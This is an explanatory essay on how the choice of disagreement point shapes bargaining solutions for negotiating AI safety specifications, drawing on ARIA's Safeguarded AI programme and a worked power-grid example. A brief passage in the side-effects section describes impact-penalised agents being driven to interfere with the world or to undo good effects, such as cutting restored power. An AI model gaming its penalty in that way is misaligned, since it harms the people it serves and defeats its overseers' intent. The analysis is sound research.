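# Disagreement points and bargaining power in negotiating AI specifications

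## AI specifications as a bargaining problem

A specification for an AI system formally states what the system must and must not bring about, precisely enough that people can check the system's behaviour against it. The people an AI system affects will often disagree about what its specification should require. One proposal is to settle the disagreement with bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide the gains from agreeing. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects an agreement based on the outcomes the parties could reach together and what each party would get if they failed to agree. Game theorists call the latter the disagreement point, or fallback. A party that would do well without a deal can hold out for more, so the fallback affects the agreement even when everybody expects the talks to succeed.

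### What a safety proof leaves open

The proposal comes out of work on "guaranteed safe" AI, a design with three parts. A world model describes the AI system's environment mathematically. A safety specification sets limits on what may happen in that environment. A verifier checks a proof that the AI system stays within those limits in the environment as modeled.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, turned this design into a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In this version, AI models help human experts write the world model, and human teams then audit it because every later guarantee depends on it. Other AI models search for the proof and deliver it with a certificate, which contains enough detail for a very simple program to confirm the result, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. A specification might cap the probability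 that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing.

A proof of this kind can show that the controller of an electricity grid keeps the yearly chance of a blackout below one in a thousand, but not that this is the right limit or how much electricity prices may rise to achieve it. Dalrymple counted this as a substantial risk of the approach, because a method for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications also works for specifications that "may not be adequately informed by all affected stakeholders". Better verification makes the problem more pressing because, as Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's rewritten thesis of May 2026, trust comes to rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up. According to Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) in *AI of the People, by the People, for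 the People*, a small number of decision-makers typically make the consequential design choices in current AI development.

### Three parties and three limits

Suppose a region wants an AI controller for its grid and is considering three specifications. The first sets a loose limit on blackout risk, which keeps electricity cheap. The second sets a strict limit, which the controller meets by cutting off remote areas first when supply runs short. The third caps how long any district may go without power. The grid operator prefers the loose limit, the hospitals prefer the strict one, and a remote rural district prefers the cap. Each party also has a minimum bar, a score below which it refuses to consent.

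| | Loose limit | Strict limit | District cap | Minimum bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Hospitals | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Rural district | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The numbers come from an abstract example in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026); the grid is added here as an illustration. No single specification meets all three parties' minimums. The strict limit comes closest, but it gives the rural district 0.2, below its minimum of 0.3. All three parties can accept a mixture in which the controller works under the loose limit 25% of the time, the strict limit 60% and the district cap 15%, which gives them averages of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32.

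Mixing options doesn't always make agreement possible. Choo and colleagues also give a case with two parties and two options, in which each party needs its favourite at least 60% of the time. No mixture can satisfy both, so the sensible response is to design better options. In the grid case, by contrast, many mixtures meet every party's minimum, and the parties disagree about which to adopt.

### Where bargaining enters

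Dalrymple, writing as davidad, included bargaining in a proposed AI design as early as 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketched a chain of components that runs from people's wishes to a deployed AI system. AI services help stakeholders express what they want in the formal language of the world model. A training process then searches for policies (complete rules for how the AI system acts) that do well under various weightings of those wishes. Next, a "bargaining solver" calculates how much utility each stakeholder would get from each policy and selects a bargaining solution that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. If the solution calls for a lottery, the draw uses a public source of verifiable random numbers.

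Stakeholders, rather than the solver, make the final decision on whether to deploy the proposed policy, after receiving reports on it and on how the world would develop under the status quo. They decide by a weighted majority vote or by another method they prefer.

The sketch's single sentence on the solver names neither a particular bargaining solution nor a fallback. The review supplies a rough baseline, since a vote against deployment presumably leaves the world on its existing course. But a majority could approve a policy that leaves the outvoted worse off than that course would have. A bargaining solution with the status quo as its fallback would rule out such a policy, so the solver could protect people whom the review would not, depending on which fallback it uses. davidad marked the draft as largely outdated in March 2024 and pointed readers to the ARIA thesis.

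The bargaining idea carried over into ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an October call for proposals that offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the social sciences, economics and law, for up to 18 months of work. Its list of open problems included "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences differ irreconcilably. ARIA suggested that researchers might combine the parties' separate lists of states to reach and states to avoid into one function that scores whole courses of events. Alternatively, they might use machine learning to explore the available trade-offs, then look for a policy that implements the bargaining solution within a reasonable number of iterations.

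ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names six funded teams. Five of them work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, safety checks that preserve privacy, and public deliberation over specifications. The team closest to the bargaining item is ASPAI, short for "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", under the social choice theorist Markus Brill. (Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.)

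ASPAI's 2026 papers mostly address related questions. Choo and colleagues ask whether a mixture acceptable to everybody exists, and how few yes-or-no questions stakeholders must answer to find it. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies lotteries that minimise the combined violation of people's standards. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) analyses two methods of training language models on human preferences as voting systems.

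*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) has the most to offer a negotiation over safety limits. It examines which options a society should consent to at all. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues find especially desirable, an option passes only if at least half the people approve of it, and minorities hold a veto that grows with their size. A group of *s* people out of *n* can block a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options, provided that every member disapproves of each option blocked. Twenty people in a hundred could thus block the quarter of the options that they jointly like least. The rule leaves the choice among the remaining options to a later stage. A bargaining solution makes that choice, so the veto rule could filter the options before a bargain but couldn't replace it.

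ARIA meanwhile stopped the strand of the programme that was to build specialised machine learning, and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, that frontier AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed capabilities anyway. The sociotechnical work continued as part of the tools effort. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the programme's interests, along with the harder case in which information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain.

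There is little sign of new funding for it, though. The tools side is fully funded, and the programme ends in late 2027. By November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, and the only open call on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page was also for cybersecurity. ARIA had planned a second sociotechnical phase of £1 million for around late 2026, but it was to be about the technology's societal impact.

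### The Nash bargaining solution

Computing a bargain requires numerical preferences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for one party. The party prefers outcomes with higher numbers and judges a lottery by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. The scores in the grid table are utilities of this kind. The feasible set contains every combination of utilities, one per party, that some available policy or lottery over policies would produce. Lotteries make this set convex, meaning any weighted average of two feasible combinations is also feasible. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no party can gain unless another loses.

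Restricting the choice to the Pareto frontier may not rule out any option. In the grid example, 0.64 times the operator's utility plus 0.32 times the hospitals' plus 0.52 times the rural district's equals 0.808 for each of the three specifications, and hence for every mixture of them. Switching from one mixture to another therefore cannot raise one party's utility without lowering another's, so every mixture lies on the frontier, including the one that gives the operator everything it wants.

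The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose in 1950. Write *F* for the feasible set, *u*ᵢ for the utility of party *i*, and *d*ᵢ for that party's fallback. The Nash bargaining solution is the point that solves

$$\max_{u \in F,\; u_i \ge d_i \text{ for all } i} \;\; \prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i)$$

Among the outcomes that give every party at least its fallback, the bargaining solution is the one that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. As *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states the problem, at least one feasible outcome must give every party at least its fallback, and theorists usually assume the feasible set is closed and convex so that a single solution exists.

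Choo and colleagues observe that stakeholders commonly judge acceptability against the system already in use. If the minimum bars in the grid example are set this way, they can serve as fallbacks. A party might also set its bar higher than what it would get without a deal, which would make the bar a demand rather than a fallback. With the bars as fallbacks, the Nash solution is roughly 22% loose limit, 62% strict limit and 16% district cap. The operator gains 0.023 over its bar, the hospitals 0.046 and the rural district 0.028, and the product of these gains is about 0.000030. The 25–60–15 mixture has a smaller product, 0.000020, so the Nash solution differs from it, and the operator does worse than under that mixture.

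Why a product? Nash derived it from four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet:

- Pareto efficiency: the agreed outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' labels changes nothing, so parties in identical positions receive the same.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, leaves the agreed outcome as it was.
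- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the agreed outcome and the fallback remain, the parties still agree on that outcome.

The product satisfies scale invariance. Doubling all of one party's utilities, its fallback included, doubles the product at every point and leaves the highest point where it was. A constant added to all of them cancels when the fallback is subtracted. This matters for specifications because nobody has a common unit for comparing a hospital's utility with a grid operator's.

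For two parties, a short proof shows that no other rule satisfies the conditions. The utilities can be rescaled so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). Because the feasible set is convex, all of it must then lie on or below the line where the two utilities add up to 2. If everything on or below that line were feasible, the set would be symmetric between the parties, so by symmetry and Pareto efficiency the agreement would be (1, 1). The actual feasible set is contained in this larger set and includes (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) remains the agreement.

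Not everybody accepts all four axioms. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) describes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as a popular alternative that drops the independence axiom. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) presents it alongside Nash's solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises the parties' gains as fractions of the most each could get, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. The choice of rule can change the outcome. When two parties divide a pie and one of them values its slice at the square root of its size, Nash's solution gives the other party two thirds, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both give it about 62%.

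All of these rules measure gains from the fallback *d*, but none of them determines what it is. Nash's axioms select an agreement only once *d* is known. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* describes it as something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". Leaving it implicit is often harmless in a wage dispute, since both sides have a fair idea of what a strike would cost them. The consequences of failing to agree on an AI specification are much less clear. Nobody might deploy the system, leaving the status quo in place, somebody might deploy an unsafe one, or a single stakeholder, possibly drawn by lot, might impose its choice on the rest. These outcomes give different values of *d*, and the same formula will usually produce different specifications from them.

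## How the fallback changes the agreement

### Dividing a fixed total

The effect is easiest to see when two parties divide a fixed total. Suppose only two specifications are available, and each party gives its own favourite a utility of 1 and the other's favourite 0. A lottery that picks the first party's favourite with probability *p* gives that party *p* and its rival 1 − *p*, so the Pareto frontier is the straight line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1. The Nash bargaining solution then maximises

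$$(u_1 - d_1)(1 - u_1 - d_2)$$

The two gains in this product always add up to 1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂, the surplus that the parties create by agreeing. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each party gets its fallback plus half the surplus:

$$u_1 = d_1 + \frac{1 - d_1 - d_2}{2} = \frac{1 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Adding 0.1 to party 1's fallback raises its agreed payoff by 0.05. Party 1 starts 0.1 higher, but the surplus shrinks by 0.1 and party 1 bears half of that loss. Lowering the rival's fallback by 0.1 has the same effect on party 1's payoff. The split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so fallbacks of (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) both lead to an even split.

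A frontier also becomes straight when the parties can pay each other in something they both value linearly, usually money. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange a token for a cent, and Bob can exchange one for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, and get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. If they can also pay each other, Bob exchanges all the tokens and they split the billion dollars equally. One reader objected that this split ignores how much better Bob is at exchanging tokens. The post's reply was that Bob's skill earns nothing unless Alice agrees, so the two are in the same position.

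### Residents and an operator

Choosing a safety limit rarely means dividing a fixed total, because the first precautions tend to be cheap and the last ones expensive. Consider the regional power grid again, now with two parties, the residents (R) and the operator (O), who negotiate the specification of its AI controller. Payoffs run from 0, a party's worst feasible outcome, to 1, its best. The numbers are invented, and the frontier is

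$$u_O = 1 - u_R^2$$

Raising the residents' payoff from 0 to 0.1 costs the operator only 0.01, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 costs 0.19. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (*u*_R − *d*_R)(1 − *u*_R² − *d*_O). Setting its derivative to zero gives a quadratic equation, and the positive root is

$$u_R = \frac{d_R + \sqrt{d_R^2 + 3(1 - d_O)}}{3}$$

We can compare three fallbacks. Under the status quo, the grid runs without the controller, which suits the operator fairly well (0.6) and the residents badly (0.1). In the worst case, both parties get 0. With a random dictator, a fair draw decides who chooses the specification. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so each party expects 0.5.

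| Fallback | Payoffs without a deal (R, O) | Agreed payoffs (R, O) | Gains (R, O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.84 | 0.30, 0.24 |
| Worst case | 0, 0 | 0.577, 0.667 | 0.577, 0.667 |
| Random dictator | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.608, 0.631 | 0.108, 0.131 |

Every row has the same parties, available specifications and bargaining rule, and only the fallback differs. The residents' payoff is about 50% higher when the fallback is a random dictator than when it is the status quo.

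The worst case and the random dictator lead to similar agreements, although their fallbacks are far apart, because a fallback can move a long way without much change in the ratio of the two sides' gains. At the Nash solution, the operator's gain divided by the residents' gain equals the frontier's rate of exchange, which is how much the operator gives up for each extra point the residents receive. In the status-quo row, 0.24 divided by 0.30 is 0.8, which is the rate of exchange where the residents get 0.40. Moving the fallback straight towards the agreed point shrinks both gains in proportion, so the ratio and the agreement stay the same. For example, fallbacks of (0, 0.52), (0.1, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.68) all lead to (0.40, 0.84).

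The line from (0, 0) to the worst-case agreement passes through (0.5, 0.577). The random dictator fallback, at (0.5, 0.5), lies slightly below that line, so the operator ends up slightly worse off. The status quo lies well above it, so the operator does much better. The agreement depends on how well one party would do without a deal relative to the other, and raising both fallbacks may not change it. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) formally requires that the agreement stay the same when the fallback moves towards it.

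### Who gains when a fallback rises

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, asked whether the best-known rules respond sensibly when one party's fallback improves and nothing else changes. The basic requirement, disagreement-point monotonicity, is that this party does not end up with less. For example, if the residents' status-quo payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the Nash agreement moves from (0.40, 0.84) to about (0.44, 0.81). The residents gain roughly 0.04 from the extra 0.1, compared with 0.05 on a straight frontier.

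The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all meet this requirement, as Bossert (1994) recounts in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*. Thomson's stronger version adds that no other party may gain. With two parties on a Pareto frontier, the added condition follows from the original requirement, since one party can gain only at the other's expense. With three or more parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can violate the stronger version.

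In a small example, the operator favours a loose limit, while the hospitals and the residents favour a strict one. Each party gets 1 from its favourite and 0 from the alternative. If all three fallbacks are 0, the Nash solution is a lottery that picks the strict limit with probability 0.67. If the hospitals then buy generators, increasing their fallback to 0.5, that probability rises to 0.79. The residents gain as much as the hospitals do, although their own fallback is still 0.

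The residents can even gain when their own fallback gets worse. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the hospitals' rises from 0 to 0.5, the residents' agreed payoff increases from 0.71 to 0.79. Bossert calls this kind of result a transfer paradox, because bargaining power passes from one party to another and the party that loses it gains. A rule that responds continuously to the fallback avoids the paradox if and only if it meets Thomson's stronger requirement.

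The egalitarian solution, which gives every party the same gain over its fallback, does meet it. Bossert also proves that, for three or more parties, this solution is the only rule that satisfies continuity, a weak form of Pareto efficiency, a guarantee that nobody falls below their fallback, and a condition on transfers of bargaining power. Under that condition, a transfer must benefit the party that gains power and harm the party that loses it, and no bystander may benefit more than the former or be harmed more than the latter.

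A good fallback helps a party only if the others need its consent. If a majority can adopt a specification, as in the final vote in davidad's 2022 design, the others may prefer to leave out a party with a good fallback, because they would have to concede more to win its support.

### Other bargaining rules

Changing the bargaining rule doesn't necessarily make the fallback less important. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the fallbacks to calculate each party's maximum, which is what it would receive if the other party got only its fallback. Under the status quo, the maximum is 0.63 for the residents and 0.99 for the operator. The solution gives the residents 0.41 and the operator 0.83, so each ends up about 59% of the way from its fallback to its maximum.

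| Fallback | Nash (R, O) | Kalai–Smorodinsky (R, O) | Egalitarian (R, O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.40, 0.84 | 0.41, 0.83 | 0.37, 0.87 |
| Worst case | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| Random dictator | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.62 |

In this example, the fallback matters much more than the rule. Switching rules under the same fallback changes the residents' payoff by at most 0.05, while switching fallbacks under the same rule can change it by 0.2 or more. On a straight frontier, the rule makes no difference. As Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) note in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, the well-known solutions all give (1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 when two parties divide a sum of money and neither is averse to risk.

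The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds to the level of the fallbacks as well as their relative position. The random dictator's (0.5, 0.5) lies on the line from (0, 0) to that rule's worst-case agreement, but the agreement still changes slightly because raising the fallback lowers the most each party could get, from 1 to 0.71 for the residents and to 0.75 for the operator. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) describes a variant, the Kalai–Rosenthal solution, which takes these maximums from the whole feasible set, so they don't depend on the fallback. The fallback still matters because the rule measures each party's progress from there towards its maximum.

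Parties could avoid arguing about what would happen without a deal by maximising a weighted sum of utilities, with weights chosen in advance. This calculation doesn't use the fallback, so with equal weights the grid parties would get (0.50, 0.75) whatever the fallback was.

One drawback of the equal-weights rule is that its result depends on the units used for each party's utility. Relabeling the residents' scale to run from 0 to 2 doesn't change what they want, but the rule would then give them their best outcome and the operator its worst. The Nash solution would stay the same. A weighted sum is meaningful only if there is some basis for comparing one party's gain with another's.

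Second, a party can end up below its fallback. If the operator would get 0.8 without a deal, it has reason to refuse the 0.75 it receives under equal weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is about cooperation among agents with different values who cannot communicate. One proposal was a more sophisticated version of the weighted sum, which puts everybody's utilities on a common scale, for instance by giving them equal variance, and then maximises the total. Treutlein rejects it partly because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be without the compromise, and favours a bargaining solution instead.

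The Nash solution and an approach with weights fixed in advance both maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The Nash weights depend on the fallback, because each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain over the fallback. In the grid example, the weight on the residents' utility is 0.8 times the weight on the operator's when the fallback is the status quo, 1.15 times when it is the worst case, and 1.22 times when it is the random dictator.

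Whether people can make that choice well is disputed. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* regards "maximise total utility" as meaningless when taken literally, and proposes comparing people by what they are willing to pay. One reader replied that utility is private and that people cannot compare it. Bossert accepts comparisons more readily, pointing out that arbitrators make them all the time when they argue that one group's loss is less serious than another's. That seems right for a grid, where almost anybody would count a failed ventilator as worse than a higher bill. But agreeing on how much worse would already settle much of the dispute between the residents and the operator.

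### When the fallback is uncertain

In practice, the parties may have to guess what would happen without a deal. If talks over the grid controller fail, the operator might drop the project or deploy a badly specified system anyway. Suppose the parties consider these equally likely, and treat dropping the project as the status quo (0.1, 0.6) and deploying the bad system as the worst case (0, 0). They could settle now, using the average fallback of (0.05, 0.3), or wait until they know which fallback applies.

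Thomson and Chun (1990) studied bargaining when the disagreement point is uncertain in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. A central condition is disagreement-point concavity, which requires that no party expect to do better by waiting for the uncertainty to resolve than by settling at once on the basis of expected payoffs. If a bargaining rule violates this condition, at least one party has a reason to stall.

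In the grid example, the Nash solution can give one party a reason to wait until the fallback is known. Settling now gives the residents 0.50 and the operator 0.75. Waiting leads to either (0.40, 0.84) or (0.577, 0.667), an average of (0.489, 0.753), so the residents prefer to settle but the operator does slightly better by waiting. If the uncertainty is instead between the status quo and a random dictator, settling still gives (0.50, 0.75), but waiting gives an average of (0.504, 0.735), so the residents prefer to wait. In both cases the gain from waiting is small, less than 0.005.

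Under the egalitarian solution, both parties prefer to settle now. They get (0.50, 0.75) if they settle and an average of (0.492, 0.742) if they wait. In general, settling now is at least as good for both parties as waiting. Because the feasible set is convex, the average of the two later agreements is feasible, and it gives the parties equal gains over the average fallback. Settling now under the egalitarian solution gives them the largest feasible equal gains over that same fallback.

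The Nash solution meets a weaker condition. If every possible fallback leads to the same agreement, as (0, 0.52) and (0.2, 0.68) do, their average leads to it too, so nobody has a reason to wait. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a family of two-party rules, the "linear solutions", from conditions on uncertain fallbacks. The family includes the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Rosenthal solutions.

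Averaging requires probabilities, and parties may have no basis for estimating how likely an unprecedented AI system is to act in a given way. In *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, Bossert and Peters (1999) assume instead that each party is cautious and considers only its smallest gain across the possible fallbacks. They call a set of agreements, one for each fallback, efficient if no other set would raise every party's smallest gain.

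The Nash solution can fail this test as well. Suppose the fallback is either (0.1, 0.6) or (0.25, 0.5). The Nash agreements are then (0.40, 0.84) and (0.50, 0.75), so across the two cases the residents' smallest gain is 0.25 and the operator's is 0.24. If the parties agreed instead on (0.39, 0.848) and (0.505, 0.745), their smallest gains would rise to about 0.255 and 0.245, because each party would give up a little in the case where it gains more in exchange for a little in the other case.

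Bossert and Peters prove that a Pareto-efficient rule passes their test only if changing the fallback never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. The egalitarian solution passes because it makes all gains rise and fall together. If the parties are optimists who look only at their largest gain, no rule passes.

So the egalitarian solution does better than Nash's on both tests of uncertainty, as it did on the test with three parties. But equalising gains makes sense only if a gain of 0.1 means the same for the operator as for the residents. Nash designed his solution to avoid that assumption, and uncertainty about the fallback adds to the disadvantages of avoiding it.

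### How people respond to fallbacks

Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested in the laboratory whether people respond to fallbacks as the theory predicts. Pairs of participants divided a sum of money, and each participant received a disagreement payoff if the pair failed to agree. These payoffs ranged from 5% to 45% of the sum. The experimenters drew new payoffs at random in every round, told both participants what they were, and matched people with changing opponents.

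The participants played one of two games. In the first, both named a demand at the same time. If the demands totaled no more than the available sum, each received what they had asked for. Otherwise, both received their disagreement payoffs. In the second, they could exchange offers freely until a deadline.

Because the frontier is straight, the theory predicts that an extra pound in a participant's own fallback will raise what they get by 50p, and an extra pound in the opponent's will lower it by 50p. In the game with simultaneous demands, the observed effect was about 20p for a participant's own fallback and slightly less for the opponent's. When participants could exchange offers freely, both effects were about 30p. Overall, people responded about half as much as predicted, in both early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made no difference. A simple model in which people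 also care about what others receive could explain the result, but risk aversion could not.

Perhaps the participants ignored advantages they had received by chance. In their 2017 follow-up, Anbarci and Feltovich therefore made people earn their fallbacks. At the University of Aberdeen, 176 participants spent five minutes at a time using a key to turn letters into numbers, for 15p per completed word, and then bargained over £10. Their task earnings served as their disagreement payoffs. Some participants had longer words to encode, which made the fallbacks unequal. In about a quarter of the pairs, one participant earned more than £5, so an even split would have paid that person less than their fallback.

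The table gives the combined response to both fallbacks as a share of the predicted response.

| | Simultaneous demands | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half the sum | 27% | 67% |
| One fallback above half the sum | 70% | 82% |

Agreements responded less to the fallbacks than theory predicts, even when negotiators had earned their fallbacks. The shortfall mostly disappeared when one fallback exceeded half the sum, so that an even split would give that negotiator less than the fallback. Exact 50–50 splits then fell from about half of all agreements to below 8%. The response was statistically compatible with the full theoretical prediction only when negotiators could also exchange offers freely.

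People can be even more inclined to split equally when they meet in person. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which participants bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the result. Many agreed to equal splits, even though some could have collected far more by refusing.

These were two-person bargains over small sums of money, very different from a dispute over blackout limits. But they suggest a difference between negotiating a specification and computing one. People who negotiate in person may give less weight to a gap between their fallbacks because an even split seems fair. A solver that computes the Nash solution would give the gap full weight, including any error in estimating it. On a straight frontier, overstating the operator's fallback by 0.1 would shift 0.05 from the residents to the operator, about twice the shift implied by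 the 2013 participants' behaviour.

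## The status quo and the worst case as fallbacks

A solver that gives full weight to each party's fallback needs a value for that fallback. Two obvious candidates are the status quo, meaning how things would go without the AI system, and the worst case, meaning how badly they could possibly go. Nash's axioms give no reason to prefer either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) faced the same problem in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where moral theories "bargain" over what a morally uncertain person should do. Moral theories cannot leave a negotiation, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treated the fallback as a choice to be judged by the decisions it leads to. Stakeholders in an AI system can leave, and the world would then go on in some particular way, which is the main reason to consider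 the status quo first.

### What the status quo guarantees

With the status quo as the fallback, no party expects an agreement to leave it worse off than if the system had never been deployed. Every party has a reason to take part, even if the parties distrust each other and share no idea of fairness. A good specification needs their cooperation. For instance, hospitals know which patients depend on ventilators at home and could withhold that information.

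Using the status quo as the fallback also matches how engineers tend to judge a new system. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals described the programme's aim as better performance and robustness "compared to existing operations". A power grid already has records of outages, repair times and bills, so negotiators have some evidence to start from.

But guaranteeing each party at least what it gets under the status quo strengthens any party that is already doing well, whether or not it deserves to be. It can also make agreement impossible. Suppose several groups are paying for safety tests of an AI system, and each will spend its own share of the budget as it likes unless they adopt a joint plan. If every group has a project that suits it perfectly, any joint plan will leave at least one group worse off than if it had spent its share alone. Setting the fallback at zero would make compromises possible,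 but some groups would rather have their share of the money back.

### Today's state or a forecast

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing side effects have a similar problem. To penalise an agent for changing the world, they need a baseline to compare the world with. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, discusses two candidates. The first is the state of the world when the agent started running. Other people and natural processes also change the world, so this baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with them and put everything back as it was.

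The other candidate for the baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. Using this baseline removes the reason to interfere, but gives the agent a reason to undo its own effects, including good ones. A controller that had restored power to a village might cut it off again to get closer to the baseline.

A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalise one action repeatedly and never penalises inaction. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) stresses that inaction isn't always safe. If a moving car's controller does nothing, the car may crash, so an agent that causes the same crash isn't penalised. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018)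 suggests "following the road" as a better baseline, but concedes that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to a particular task.

Negotiators face a similar choice between today's state and a forecast as the fallback. Today's state is easier to measure, but the parties may be unable to keep it. Suppose that an old power station currently gives the residents 0.7 and the operator 0.6, and that it must soon close. On the frontier from the earlier grid example, giving the residents 0.7 leaves the operator at most 0.51, so if today's state is the fallback, no specification is acceptable to both. If the fallback is instead the (0.3, 0.4) they expect after the closure, the Nash solution gives them (0.56, 0.69), and both gain by agreeing.

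The forecast fallback depends on the period the forecast covers. Suppose the grid's existing equipment will last four more years and then fail, leaving both parties with a payoff of 0. Over four years the fallback is (0.1, 0.6), as in the original example, but over eight years it averages (0.05, 0.3). If the payoffs from each specification stay constant, doubling the period raises the residents' agreed payoff from 0.40 to 0.50. As the period lengthens further, their payoff approaches 0.577, the result under the worst-case fallback. The operator would therefore argue for a short period and the residents for a long one, even if they agreed about when the equipment would fail.

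### Other people's AI, and other people's deals

Rejecting one AI system doesn't prevent the use of another. If the region rejects this controller, the operator might buy one from another developer. Suppose the rival controller would give the residents 0.2 and the operator 0.8.

| What happens without a deal | Fallback (R, O) | Agreed payoffs (R, O) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing equipment, next four years | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.40, 0.84 |
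| Existing equipment, next eight years | 0.05, 0.3 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Rival developer's controller | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.33, 0.89 |

The rival controller would serve the residents better than the existing equipment does, but its availability reduces what they get from the negotiation by 0.07 because it improves the operator's fallback more than theirs.

With more powerful AI, the most important choice in forecasting what follows a failed negotiation could be whether to include other developers. Someone who expects competitors to deploy dangerous systems anyway will see failure as a step towards catastrophe, while someone who leaves competitors out will see it as a return to ordinary life. These two people could compute different bargains even if they agreed about every available specification.

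Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that everybody acts alone if the talks fail. Treutlein gives a three-party example that fits two competing firms and their customers. When the firms act separately, each gets 5 and the customers get 15. If the firms collude, each gets 8 and the customers get only 5. An agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, which is better for everybody than acting alone. But the firms would abandon it to collude, and no feasible agreement gives the firms 8 each while leaving the customers with 15.

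Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using "everybody acts alone" as the fallback, and suggests instead using the best a party could get if the others formed whatever groups were worst for it, provided those groups pursued their own interests efficiently and made no threats. This lowers the customers' fallback from 15 to 5 and leaves the firms' at 5. A stable agreement is then compatible with the fallback, but the Nash solution may not select one. With every fallback at 5, the Nash solution gives the firms 7 each and the customers 11, and the firms could still get 8 each by colluding.

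### When the forecast is wrong

Whoever prepares the forecast can change the agreement without changing anybody's preferences. Suppose the residents would get 0.3 without the controller, perhaps because they are about to install batteries, but the forecast leaves this out and gives them 0.1. The Nash solution based on the forecast gives them 0.40, instead of the 0.48 they would get with the correct figure. Because the forecast makes them appear to need a deal more than they do, they lose 0.08 of their payoff to lowering the operator's costs.

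A larger error can defeat the purpose of the status-quo fallback. If the residents would get 0.45 without a deal, the agreement at 0.40 makes them worse off, despite a predicted gain of 0.30. The guarantee holds only if the forecast understates their fallback by no more than the predicted gain.

Errors in the other direction can prevent a deal. If the forecast puts the residents' fallback at 0.3 and the operator's at 0.95, no specification appears acceptable to both, since the operator can get at most 0.91 when the residents get 0.3. If the operator's true fallback is 0.6, the two sides have missed an agreement that would have given the residents about 0.48 and the operator about 0.77.

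Each party thus has a reason to present its own prospects without an agreement as good and everyone else's as bad. The party with the best data and analysts will find this easiest. A grid operator probably has detailed models of its future costs, while a rural district may have only a few years of incomplete outage records. Once the parties agree and deploy the controller, nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement, so events will not expose a wrong forecast. The parties could compare the forecast with what happened in similar regions where talks broke down, but there may not be any, and regions where talks fail may differ from those where they succeed.

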